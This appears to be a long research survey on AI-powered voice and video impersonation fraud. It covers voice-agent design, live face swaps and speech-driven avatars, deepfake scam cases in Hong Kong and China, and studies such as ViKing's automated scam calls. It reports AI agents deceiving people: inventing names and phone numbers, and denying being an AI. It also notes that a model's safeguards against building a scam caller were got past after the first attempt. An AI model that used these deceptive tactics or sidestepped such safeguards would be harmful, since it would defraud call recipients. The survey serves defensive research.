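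OpenAI splits the work between two models. GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a larger text model, which reasons in the background while GPT-Live keeps talking. According to Uberti and Malkani, the larger model loads the conversation at the start of the call so that it can respond faster, but the voice model can fill only so much time if an answer is slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra behind it, ranked first on a test of spoken customer-service tasks, so the split recovers much of the lost reasoning.

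In the Spanish phone test, GPT-Live started speaking before it had the result in 65% of the replies that depended on a price or compensation figure. It typically started about two thirds of a second early. Its median wait for the result was 2.5 seconds, against 2.6 for Pipecat and 3.1 for LiveKit, so it mostly covered the delay with talk. Smaller research teams have found it harder to combine live conversation with an outside language model. The model in *Context Spanning* (2026), which uses this design, took turns quickly but was weaker at interruptions, pauses and conversations in which each exchange builds on the last. Training it to produce more backchannels made more of them come across as attempts to take over the conversation.

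A pipeline also gives the operator more control. Every reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so the operator can log it, block it or replace any part of the chain, including the voice. A pipeline therefore suits a caller who needs to copy a particular person's voice. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live has a set of predefined voices and safeguards meant to prevent it from imitating a real person, though developers can steer its tone and pace with written instructions. Dessa gives the least control. "Nobody steers it," Block says of the clips, in which the model chooses its own words and even its own voice. A fraudster needs a caller that sticks to a pretext, so a model like that would be a poor choice unless someone found a way to direct it.

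A caller who only plays a role, such as a bank clerk, can use a fixed voice, so a steerable full-duplex model may be the better tool, though nobody has shown how much more persuasive it would be. Heiding and colleagues included a full-duplex model, Llama Full Duplex, among the voices they tested, but people judging a recording cannot interrupt the caller, spell out a password or wait for it to answer a question. Full-duplex models differ most from a pipeline in these live exchanges.

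## How a false face is shown on a live video call

On a video call, the other person expects to see a face that moves with the voice. Software can supply one in two ways. A face swap replaces the face of a live person on camera with someone else's, so a human still has to act the part. A video avatar is a synthetic face and body generated to match speech, with no person on camera, so an autonomous AI agent can use one.

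### Swapping the face of a person on camera

A face-swap program processes the webcam video frame by frame. It finds the face, marks points around the eyes, nose and mouth, and crops the face to a standard position. A neural network then draws the target's face with the operator's pose and expression. The program blends the drawn face into the original frame and passes the result to a virtual camera, which the calling app treats as an ordinary webcam. The video still shows the operator's body and room.

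Some face-swapping programs use a network trained on one person, and others need only photographs. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested a free tool of each kind on a computer with one consumer graphics card. The photo method used to be slightly too slow for live high-definition video. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), a single-photo version took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of such video, handling about 26 frames a second when the footage was shot at 30. It would have kept up at a lower resolution. The operator must also somewhat resemble the target. Firc and colleagues matched the two by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either is especially likely to spoil the swap.

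The usual faults in a live face swap are flicker, visible edges around the swapped face, a likeness that drifts when the head turns far to the side, and errors where a hand crosses the face. Firc and colleagues tested which movements expose a swap. They recorded six volunteers in 108 short sessions, a third of them genuine, and ran the video through a detection program that had not been trained on output from either face-swapping tool. They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake session as more suspicious than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

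The AUC was 0.88 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.99 across the movements they made on request. Turning or leaning the head seemed to help most, though with only six people the figures for single types of movement are uncertain. Smiling or raising the eyebrows made little difference. In an ordinary call people mostly face the camera and change expression, which face swaps handle best.

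Unexpectedly, covering part of the face made swaps by the photo-based tool harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.91 when the volunteer sat still. This is probably because the tool can leave objects in front of the face untouched, but the researchers did not test it without that feature. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a similar result on a Microsoft Teams call, where a man using commercial software on a gaming laptop appeared with the reporter's face. He pinched his cheek and covered his nose without breaking the illusion. Watching for a hand to pass over the face is therefore becoming a weaker test.

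Swapping the face also takes time. Volunteers with a swapped face typically needed about a second longer before the checking software accepted a requested movement. Part of that second comes from the software's difficulty in recognising the movement, so the picture itself lags by less. Even a small lag makes the lips trail the voice unless the sound is delayed to match.

### Generating a face from speech

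With *AVTR-1*, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) released a complete avatar system that needs only a portrait and a stream of speech. The speech can come from any voice agent, whether a pipeline or a speech-to-speech model. Every 200 milliseconds, a motion model predicts the next five frames of movement. It describes each frame with 42 numbers for the rotation of the head and the shape of the brows, eyes and mouth. Another program then warps the portrait to match and pastes the moving face back into the picture. This produces 25 frames a second, and two of the four gaming graphics cards the team tested could sustain that rate.

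The model also takes in the other person's voice, so the avatar can react while it listens. Older "talking head" software animates a face from its own speech alone. Kravtsov and colleagues found that the other person's speech helped predict the listener's movements for real people and for the three systems that receive both voices, but not for the talking heads.

An avatar adds to the delay that a voice agent already has. A mouth starts to form a sound before making it, so the model needs some of the upcoming speech to draw each frame. *AvatarForcing* (2026), which describes a different speech-driven avatar, counts this "look-ahead" as part of the delay between sound and picture. AVTR-1 gets its look-ahead by drawing one 200-millisecond block behind the speech it has received. New speech also waits for the next block to begin, and the program starts drawing 100 milliseconds before the frames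 are due.

The avatar delayed audible replies by an average of 390 milliseconds with one commercial voice agent and 454 with another. Kravtsov and colleagues combined the larger figure with published delays for a typical voice agent and network, and estimated that the avatar would start speaking 1.76 seconds after the other person stopped. Without the avatar, the delay would be about 1.29 seconds. The avatar is also slower to interrupt, because it keeps talking for over a third of a second after the voice agent sends a stop signal. However, the face keeps moving during the wait, which may make a pause seem more like thought than it would on a phone call.

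The software helps keep lips and speech in sync by pairing each frame with its own 40 milliseconds of sound before sending either. If a frame is late, sound and picture pause together. The avatar's limits come from the photograph it is made from. The head keeps the size and position it had in the photograph, the shoulders do not move, and there is no hand to raise in front of the face. The lighting also comes from the photograph, so it would not change if someone supposedly switched on a lamp.

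AVTR-1 reacts only to sound, so its face would not respond if the other person held up an object. The language model behind it might respond, since several commercial voice models accept pictures or low-frame-rate video while they talk. *Video FDB*, a preprint from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes agents that combine sight, a visible face and full-duplex conversation as only beginning to emerge.

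Other developers generate the whole picture instead of warping a portrait. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one system that adds the upper body and hand gestures from a single image, and another in which spoken instructions can redirect a character while the video is streaming. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) presents a model that generates the voice and picture together. Its speed was measured on a data-centre chip.

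Keeping a face the same over a long call has been difficult. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing real-time systems struggle with visual consistency, and presents one that can stream for any length of time. The longer of the two tests in *Omni-LiveAvatar* lasts about a minute, far shorter than the fake support calls described earlier. Primas (2026), founder of the avatar company LemonSlice, says in *Voice agents with Realtime Video* that a photorealistic face is only the beginning of what an avatar would need to pass for a human on a video call.

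### What viewers notice

The controlled studies of viewers use recorded clips, so they apply only indirectly to live calls. In a University of Florida study (2026), people correctly sorted real and fake videos about two thirds of the time, while detection programs did no better than chance. People seemed to notice small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. With still photographs, programs were up to 97% accurate and people did no better than chance. In the video experiment, which *Is this real?* reports in detail, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips from a public collection that is several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current software.

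Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed people silent clips with no time limit. Viewers accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as genuine, and 32% when the clip showed a well-known public figure. Familiarity did not help them detect the fakes, although knowing a face from television is different from knowing a colleague's.

Participants in both studies knew they were looking for fakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested people who had not been warned. Some watched five genuine videos, while others watched four of the same videos and a deepfake, and the researchers asked everyone whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Those who had seen the deepfake were no more likely to say yes.

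Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on live calls, with people who don't know that the face might be false. A false face could be easier or harder to spot there. The software has to draw each frame in about a thirtieth of a second, with no chance to fix mistakes, and the viewer can ask the caller to do something unexpected. But the picture is often small, and the viewer may blame any blur on a poor connection. As with the voice studies, the two-thirds figure is probably too optimistic for a real call.

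### How live the known cases were

The most famous case is the theft of about $25 million from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. An employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and proposed a confidential transaction. According to China Daily (2024), his doubts faded when he joined a video conference and saw people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million to five bank accounts.

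In a Hong Kong fraud case, the video shown on the call was a recording. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), police officer Baron Chan says that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake, and that the videos involved no dialogue with him. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, repeats the police finding. The fraudsters made the video from public footage of the finance chief. After giving instructions in the meeting, they ended it on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. A recording could work because a junior employee does not expect to say much while a senior executive gives orders.

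The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that, according to police, the fraudsters also held "one-to-one" video conferences with staff. Those calls may have been live, but the police have not described any fake face that answered questions, and none did in the group meeting that persuaded the victim.

Recordings may explain other cases too. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake finance chief, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. The government said the suspect had probably altered public videos and played them in the meeting. Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670,000 in a scam* (2025) describes a Zoom call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate a company's chief executive and others. The victim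 then transferred more than $499,000. The description of the call fits either a recording or a live face swap.

A romance-scam ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024 used fake faces on live video calls. Police arrested 27 people and put the losses at more than HK$360 million (about $46 million). The scammers texted men while posing as attractive women, courted them, and then steered them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. When a victim asked for a video call, software changed the scammer's own face and voice, as a police superintendent explained in The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. A recording would hardly have been enough, because a victim who thinks he is in a relationship expects answers on such a call.

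In this scam, a worker controlled the impersonation and chose what to say. Yeung's *Deepfake romance scam raked in $46 million from men across Asia* describes a training manual and separate departments for each stage. The $46 million is the total for the whole operation, and the police did not say how much of it depended on video calls.

The $622,000 theft that circulated in September 2026 took place in April 2023. CaraComp's *Deepfake video call* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-recognition software, combines a recent police warning from Himachal Pradesh in India with this theft, which Chinese police had publicised in May 2023. According to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023), a businessman named Guo got a video call on the messaging app WeChat on 20 April 2023 from someone who appeared to be a friend. The caller said he was bidding on a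 project and needed to use Guo's company account, and Guo sent 4.3 million yuan. Police and the bank stopped 3.37 million of it.

CaraComp's post says the caller "wasn't a person at all", but nothing in the police account supports that. Police said the fraudster had used AI to swap the face and imitate the voice, which suggests a human operator, although a short clip followed by messages could also fit. In the Chinese newspaper article *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (Nanhai Today, 2023), a police expert says press reports had described details of some of these cases inaccurately. Police knew of fewer than ten such cases in China at the time.

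No publicly documented fraud has used an autonomous avatar to hold the conversation. In cases with enough evidence to tell, the fraudsters played a recording or appeared live with a swapped face. Reports could miss some uses of avatars, as they could with autonomous phone callers, because a victim cannot easily tell an avatar from a face swap.

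## How the agent plans what to say

An agent with a cloned voice or a generated face still needs something to choose its words. Before language models existed, phone software could hold a limited conversation by following a script. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that a Chinese online lender used to call borrowers who had missed a payment. It sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay or a request for more time, and read out a prepared reply. If the answer fitted none of them, for example because the borrower was shouting, it read out a closing message and hung up. A language model writes a new reply each time, so it can respond to questions that nobody foresaw.

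### Persona, goal and memory

The operator of ViKing, the research system for automated scam calls, gives the model a persona with a name, something to obtain, a manner of speaking and a backstory. Each time the person on the line finishes speaking, the software sends the model the persona and a transcript of the call so far, and the model writes the next line. The model has no other memory of the conversation. The transcript is enough for a call of a few minutes, because current models can take in far more text than such a call produces. To use something from an earlier call, the software has to have saved notes from it and include them in what it sends. The commercial model's safeguards blocked the researchers' first attempt at such a caller, but not later ones.

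The model sometimes confuses the two people in the transcript. ViKing introduced itself by a volunteer's name, and once asked a volunteer for their own phone number when it was supposed to get the chief executive's. Figueiredo and colleagues found few such errors, and 71% of the volunteers thought ViKing had responded to their questions and comments mostly or very effectively. One volunteer was impressed that it could take in several pieces of information at once and address each.

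Handling a refusal is harder. An early version of ViKing was so persistent that calls became long and expensive, and the researchers had to instruct it to give up sooner. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a sales agent built from a call centre's recordings. The agent came close to human staff on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuading people and answering objections.

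The model also has to decide when to end the call. ViKing hung up once it had the information or the person seemed unwilling to help. Of the 116 volunteers who did not reveal the secret they held, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. ViKing treated these responses as the end of the conversation, although a human fraudster might have accepted the transfer and tried again.

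A language model can judge quite well from the words alone whether a call is worth continuing. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025), GPT-4.1 assessed past sales calls by human staff at a European telecoms firm, where unsuccessful calls lasted almost three minutes on average. If the model had been able to end calls after 60 or 90 seconds, the firm would have kept 130 of 132 sales and spent 36% less time on the phone.

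ViKing's successful scam calls lasted 92 seconds on average, compared with 109 for all its scam attempts. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But ViKing hung up as soon as it succeeded, which would make successful calls shorter anyway.

### Inventing details

When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes up a plausible one. This can help an impersonator, who needs to supply personal details when asked, though it is a serious fault in a medical or legal assistant. When one volunteer asked ViKing for its full name and email address, it replied that it was Michael Harris, a vice president at CyberNest Technologies, and gave a matching email address. When another asked for a phone number, it said it understood the need for verification and made up a number.

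Another volunteer asked whether the caller knew the name of the chief executive whose number it wanted. ViKing answered, "His name is Jonathan Smith," and described several meetings with him. The name was wrong, and the volunteer ended the call.

Inventing details about the caller is safer than inventing details about the listener's company, because the listener already knows their own company. A secretary can't tell during a call whether CyberNest has a Michael Harris, but knows who runs their own company. Even a mistake about the listener's company does not always end the call. One volunteer, who worked for an IT company, gave out a chief executive's number. They wrote afterwards that they would never give such a number to someone who didn't know the executive's name, and then admitted being unsure whether they had done the right thing.

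Invented details also fail as soon as someone checks them outside the call. No Michael Harris would have answered at the made-up number. Unless the software saves what the model invented, the same caller could give a different job title the next day.

### Before and between calls

An agent with web access can look up facts it would otherwise have to invent. The name that ended ViKing's call, for example, would be easy to find for most real companies. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system by Kim and colleagues in which several agents searched the web for people's contact details. They collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. By that measure, more than a quarter of the phone numbers were wrong, which is a bigger problem for a caller than for someone sending emails.

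An attacker's agent could also build a pretext from a profile of the target compiled from public sources. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) presents a tool that compiles such profiles of academics to defend them against whaling, which is phishing aimed at prominent people. The profiles include grants, courses, talks, committee roles, social media accounts and the channels the person probably uses to communicate.

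An agent can use one call to prepare for another. When ViKing posed as a courier, many volunteers gave it the company's address and opening hours, which were not secret. Mentioning such details in a later call may make the caller seem genuine. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, warns that several agents could each ask for a different harmless piece of information and combine the answers.

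An agent with an email or messaging account could also follow up in writing. Some volunteers asked ViKing for an email, which it had no way to send. A more complete system could send the email and then call again to ask whether it had arrived, and the email and the call might seem to confirm each other. Fraudsters already combine channels this way. The fake finance chief in Hong Kong, for example, moved from video to instant messages.

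### How well AI argues in text

None of this shows how persuasive the model is in conversation. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used written chat. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

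The lay people among the human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Most of the persuaders had strong incentives, because the tournament's best performers, the debaters and the canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The ordinary lay people could win only £10. Most of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

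| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament-selected lay people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won because it wrote much more. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human.

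Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups that made more claims generally changed opinions more. However, the coached debaters appear to have made only four or five and did as well as the restricted AI, so the number of claims can't explain everything. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

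In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. A fraudster, though, needs the effect to last only until the victim has paid. Opinions may also be harder to change outside paid studies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion over a longer period had little effect.

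### What changes when the words are spoken

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, but their figures suggest the AI would lose much of its lead on the phone. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o. The conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers together. At that pace, one 294-word reply would take two minutes and twenty seconds. Six replies, the typical number in the text experiments, would take 14 minutes, with no time for the other person to speak.

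Listeners can't skim a long message the way readers can. In the text chats of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbot typically wrote 614 words to the person's 68. A phone call with that balance would sound like a lecture. One volunteer found ViKing too wordy, though even a 15-second reply is only about 30 words at the pace above.

People also communicate faster by phone. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak nearly four times as fast. If AI is more persuasive in text because it produces more words, an autonomous caller should persuade only about as well as a skilled human caller. This is an inference, but it fits Heiding and colleagues' finding that the best AI voices scored about as well as humans in recorded scam calls.

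The restricted AI still equalled the coached debaters, who changed opinions about twice as much as lay people did. An AI caller of that standard might argue better than most people a scam operation could hire. But a human voice may carry warmth or authority that typing hides, which would help human callers.

Direct evidence on spoken persuasion by AI is limited. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale, and assigned most of them to a spoken conversation with an AI model. When the researchers told the model to take the position that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved about one point in that direction compared with the control group. The opposite position produced a shift of 0.4 points. The study had no human persuaders and no text version, so it shows that AI speech can change opinions but not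 how its effect compares with that of human persuaders or text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found an effect in audio, but only 24 people took part and they could read a transcript as they listened.

The spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' study suggest that people are poor judges of what is persuading them. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed, and it often changed the subject. They found it about as persuasive as when it argued the other side properly. Flattery was associated with higher persuasiveness ratings but not with larger changes of opinion.

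### Opinions, purchases and passwords

A fraudster needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not lead them to do so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most.

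How well an agent persuades also depends on the topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Talking to the model made people more likely to put a small bonus into an investment than reading information cards did, but it did not significantly change whether they gave up money for a political cause or a food supplement. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, raised the share of its political replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the model persuaded no more people on those topics than when it was given only a goal.

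Sales are closer to fraud, because the customer has to pay. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted such books, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 100 shopping, travel and service websites between May and September 2026. Offering visitors a chat with an AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10%. On the 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the AI bought or booked something or made a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Each AI conversation cost 6 cents, 1.8% of what a human one cost.

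These figures come from the founder of the company that sells the agent, and nobody independent reviewed the analysis. The agent also wrote instead of speaking, told customers that it was an AI, and dealt with people who had chosen to visit the site, whereas someone who answers an unexpected call has not decided to buy anything.

The best evidence on calls that ask for money comes from the Chinese lender's debt collection. Choi and colleagues compared borrowers whom the lender had randomly assigned to software or human callers. The share of borrowers who promised to pay on the first answered call was 21 percentage points lower with the software, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the software. But the software had a plainly synthetic voice and scripted replies, so a modern language model might do better.

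Concealing that the caller is AI, as an impersonator would, could also make a large difference. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers were as effective as proficient human staff at selling loan renewals, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI. This result may not apply to debt collection, because the loan was an attractive offer, unlike paying an overdue debt.

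Obtaining a password or an urgent payment differs from all of these because the victim only has to be convinced of who is calling. An employee who believes that the caller works in IT may hand over a password because helping IT is part of the job. After their calls with ViKing, 35% of the volunteers said they had felt somewhat obliged to share information or interested in doing so, and some gave it out despite feeling uneasy. A password takes a few seconds to say, so being able to produce hundreds of words of argument hardly helps. A believable voice, a quick reply and knowing the chief executive's name matter more.

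The results from text chat apply more directly to slow frauds, such as fake romances and investment schemes. In these, the victim does have to form new beliefs about a person or a product, and much of the conversation happens in messages, where the AI can write at any length. Researchers have tested this gradual trust-building in a week-long trial. The live call may serve mainly to remove the victim's last doubts about someone they have been writing to for weeks.

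## Trials of complete systems on people

An ideal test of an autonomous caller would randomly assign unsuspecting people to a call from either the AI or a skilled human, with both using the same pretext to ask for something the person could really lose. Every published trial lacks at least one of these conditions, partly because researchers cannot ethically steal passwords, and its compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which are missing.

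### Live calls for made-up secrets

Figueiredo and colleagues came closest to testing a complete system in live use. They recruited 240 volunteers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to play a company secretary. Each volunteer had a page of company information on screen, some of it public, such as the address and annual revenue, and some of it sensitive. ViKing then phoned each volunteer three times. In two calls it posed as a courier or a possible business partner and asked for public information. In the other it tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's Social Security number or the secretary's password. The volunteers did not know that the caller was software or that one call was a scam attempt.

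ViKing got the secret from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told people beforehand. Four groups of 60 received increasingly explicit instructions. In each group, 20 people got the call about each secret.

| Instructions before the calls | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
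| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| A video adds that phone attackers have targeted the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Disclosure of the chief executive's number fell from 85% to 40% once the instructions listed direct phone numbers as sensitive. Many volunteers had probably not thought of the number as a secret, so the high rates in the first two rows partly reflect not knowing the rules. The list also led more people to refuse outright. After the general warning, 16 volunteers put the caller off and 5 refused, compared with 11 and 25 after the list. There were only three fewer disclosures with the video, a difference that could easily be chance.

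These rates do not carry over directly to real offices. The volunteers had nothing to lose by reading out an invented password, and their job in the game was to be helpful on the phone. But they had all signed up for studies that may involve deception, so they may have been more alert than an ordinary secretary. The four groups also took part one after another instead of being assigned at random, though that is unlikely to explain such a large and steady fall.

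The 52% compliance rate also leaves out people whom a real caller would have failed to reach, since it covers only those who picked up and stayed for three conversations. Of the 1,099 people who opened the study, about 800 left without finishing, many of them probably before any call. The researchers also rejected 20 participants because an answering machine had taken the call.

### AI callers against human callers

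Judging uplift requires knowing how a human would have done with the same people. Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on a small scale by hiring a professional ethical hacker, someone companies pay to attack them, to make the Social Security call to 20 new volunteers who had received the strongest warning. Ten gave the number, compared with eight of the 20 who had received the same call from ViKing.

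The researchers conclude that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional. The result is compatible with that, but with 20 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from a lead of about 40 percentage points for the human to a lead of about 20 for the AI. The comparison also rests on one hacker, who recorded which calls had succeeded. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a professional would have got several times as many secrets as ViKing.

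In August 2024, an AI system competed against a human team in a phone contest at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. Contestants call people who are not expecting it and try to collect listed pieces of information, with more points for harder items. Each side had 22 minutes. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, reports that the AI collected 17 items and the humans 12, but that the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. The human team had a pretext that got it valuable items at the very start of a call, while the AI worked its way up to them.

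Carpenter built the AI system and works for KnowBe4, which sells security training, so he is not a neutral judge. He says that none of the people the AI phoned hesitated, and that the AI lost only because of its pretext, which better instructions could fix. His explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it at the contest. Each team had one short session, so a single cooperative person could have changed the result. Still, the contest is the only one of these tests in which an autonomous caller phoned people who had not agreed to take part and got real information from them. Squire notes that DEF CON now runs an AI version of the contest regularly.

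AI beat humans most clearly in text. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested whether an agent could build trust slowly, as romance scammers do. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) dates the trial to early 2025. Participants came from a university community and its networks, and believed they were in a study of how people make friends online. For seven days they messaged two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. The researchers made the agent type in short bursts, wait before answering, make occasional typos and start conversations.

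On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred trials). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI's smaller leads on reliability and on trust in online communication could be due to chance.

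Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled completed the trial, so 46% against 18% means about ten people against four. The researchers say the ten who dropped out did so for reasons unrelated to the study. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, for different reasons, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful.

The human partners were probably less effective than real scammers, as the researchers acknowledge. The partners were university staff with six hours of training, while a compound worker may have done the job for months under threat of violence. The result therefore shows that an AI can beat lightly trained people at befriending strangers by text, which matters to an operation that hires or traffics beginners, but not that it can beat the experienced scammers who take over when the victim is ready to invest. The trial also banned voice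 and video calls, so it did not test live impersonation.

Heiding and colleagues had a much larger sample of 4,100 people, who listened or read but did not converse. The researchers randomly assigned them to 37 combinations of story and voice, with about 110 people per combination if the groups were equal. The voices included six AI systems and human speakers. Besides the MasterCard, donation and sister stories, there was one about a Gmail account and one about a grandmother and the police. Participants rated the caller and said whether they would comply.

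The 16.5% who "would or might" comply with an AI caller includes both people who said yes and people who were unsure. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 32.6% would or might comply with the human donation call and 24.1% with the human call about the grandmother. The 36.1% for the cloned sister's call has a margin of error of roughly nine points in a group of about 110, so that call did not clearly do better than a human stranger asking for a donation. The AI voices that matched the human speakers were mainly those from Sesame and ElevenLabs, while others sounded noticeably less human.

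In these comparisons, AI callers performed roughly as well as competent humans. They did slightly worse than a professional in one small test and much better than beginners in another. No test found AI far more persuasive than a skilled human, but none was both large and realistic enough to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

### Whether the caller has to pass as human

Most of the volunteers ViKing called said they had soon suspected that the caller was an AI. After the researchers revealed that it was, 56% said they had suspected it immediately, 26% said they had suspected it after a few exchanges, and 4% said they had never suspected it.

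Those answers are hard to reconcile with what the same people did. If 197 of the 240 suspected an AI early on and 124 gave up a secret, then at least 81 people did both. Before the reveal, 46% had also rated the caller as mostly or highly credible. Hindsight may explain this, since people who have just learned that the caller was software can easily remember having noticed something odd. Or people may have noticed at the time and not minded. Companies use automated callers for ordinary business, and a secretary in an invented firm had little reason to think that an AI from the IT department was a fraud. In real life, people who realized they were talking to an AI would not believe its claim to be their sister, but they might still believe that it was calling from a delivery company.

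Heiding and colleagues found something similar with recordings. Their participants identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. If they took every human voice they got wrong for an AI, they suspected AI about as often when a person was speaking as when an AI was, and their d′ (the measure of how well they could tell the two apart) was between −0.2 and 0.4. People who used AI often were no better at this than people who never did.

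People were suspicious partly because of what the caller asked for. They rated the same voices as less trustworthy and less human-like in a scam story than in a neutral recording, and the transcripts showed the same pattern. An unexpected demand for money makes people more doubtful about the caller in general, including whether the caller is human.

Persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other rating, whether or not the listener thought the voice was human. The ratings alone do not support the general rule in the title of SecureLogix's *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026), a reposted news article. The same person rated the caller and decided whether to comply, and someone inclined to say yes will naturally rate the caller as persuasive. All the ratings also rose and fell together, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of a good script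 from that of a good voice.

The story had a large effect on the odds of compliance, and this is the better evidence that the script matters because the researchers assigned the stories at random. In ViKing's calls, how realistic people found the voice was only weakly correlated with whether they gave up the secret (0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People also rated the voice after the reveal, when those who had been deceived had a reason to call it convincing.

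People may respond differently to a voice they know, because it can make them stop asking who is calling. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, and participants in both roles thought it would work best in a story about a family emergency, such as a car accident or an arrest.

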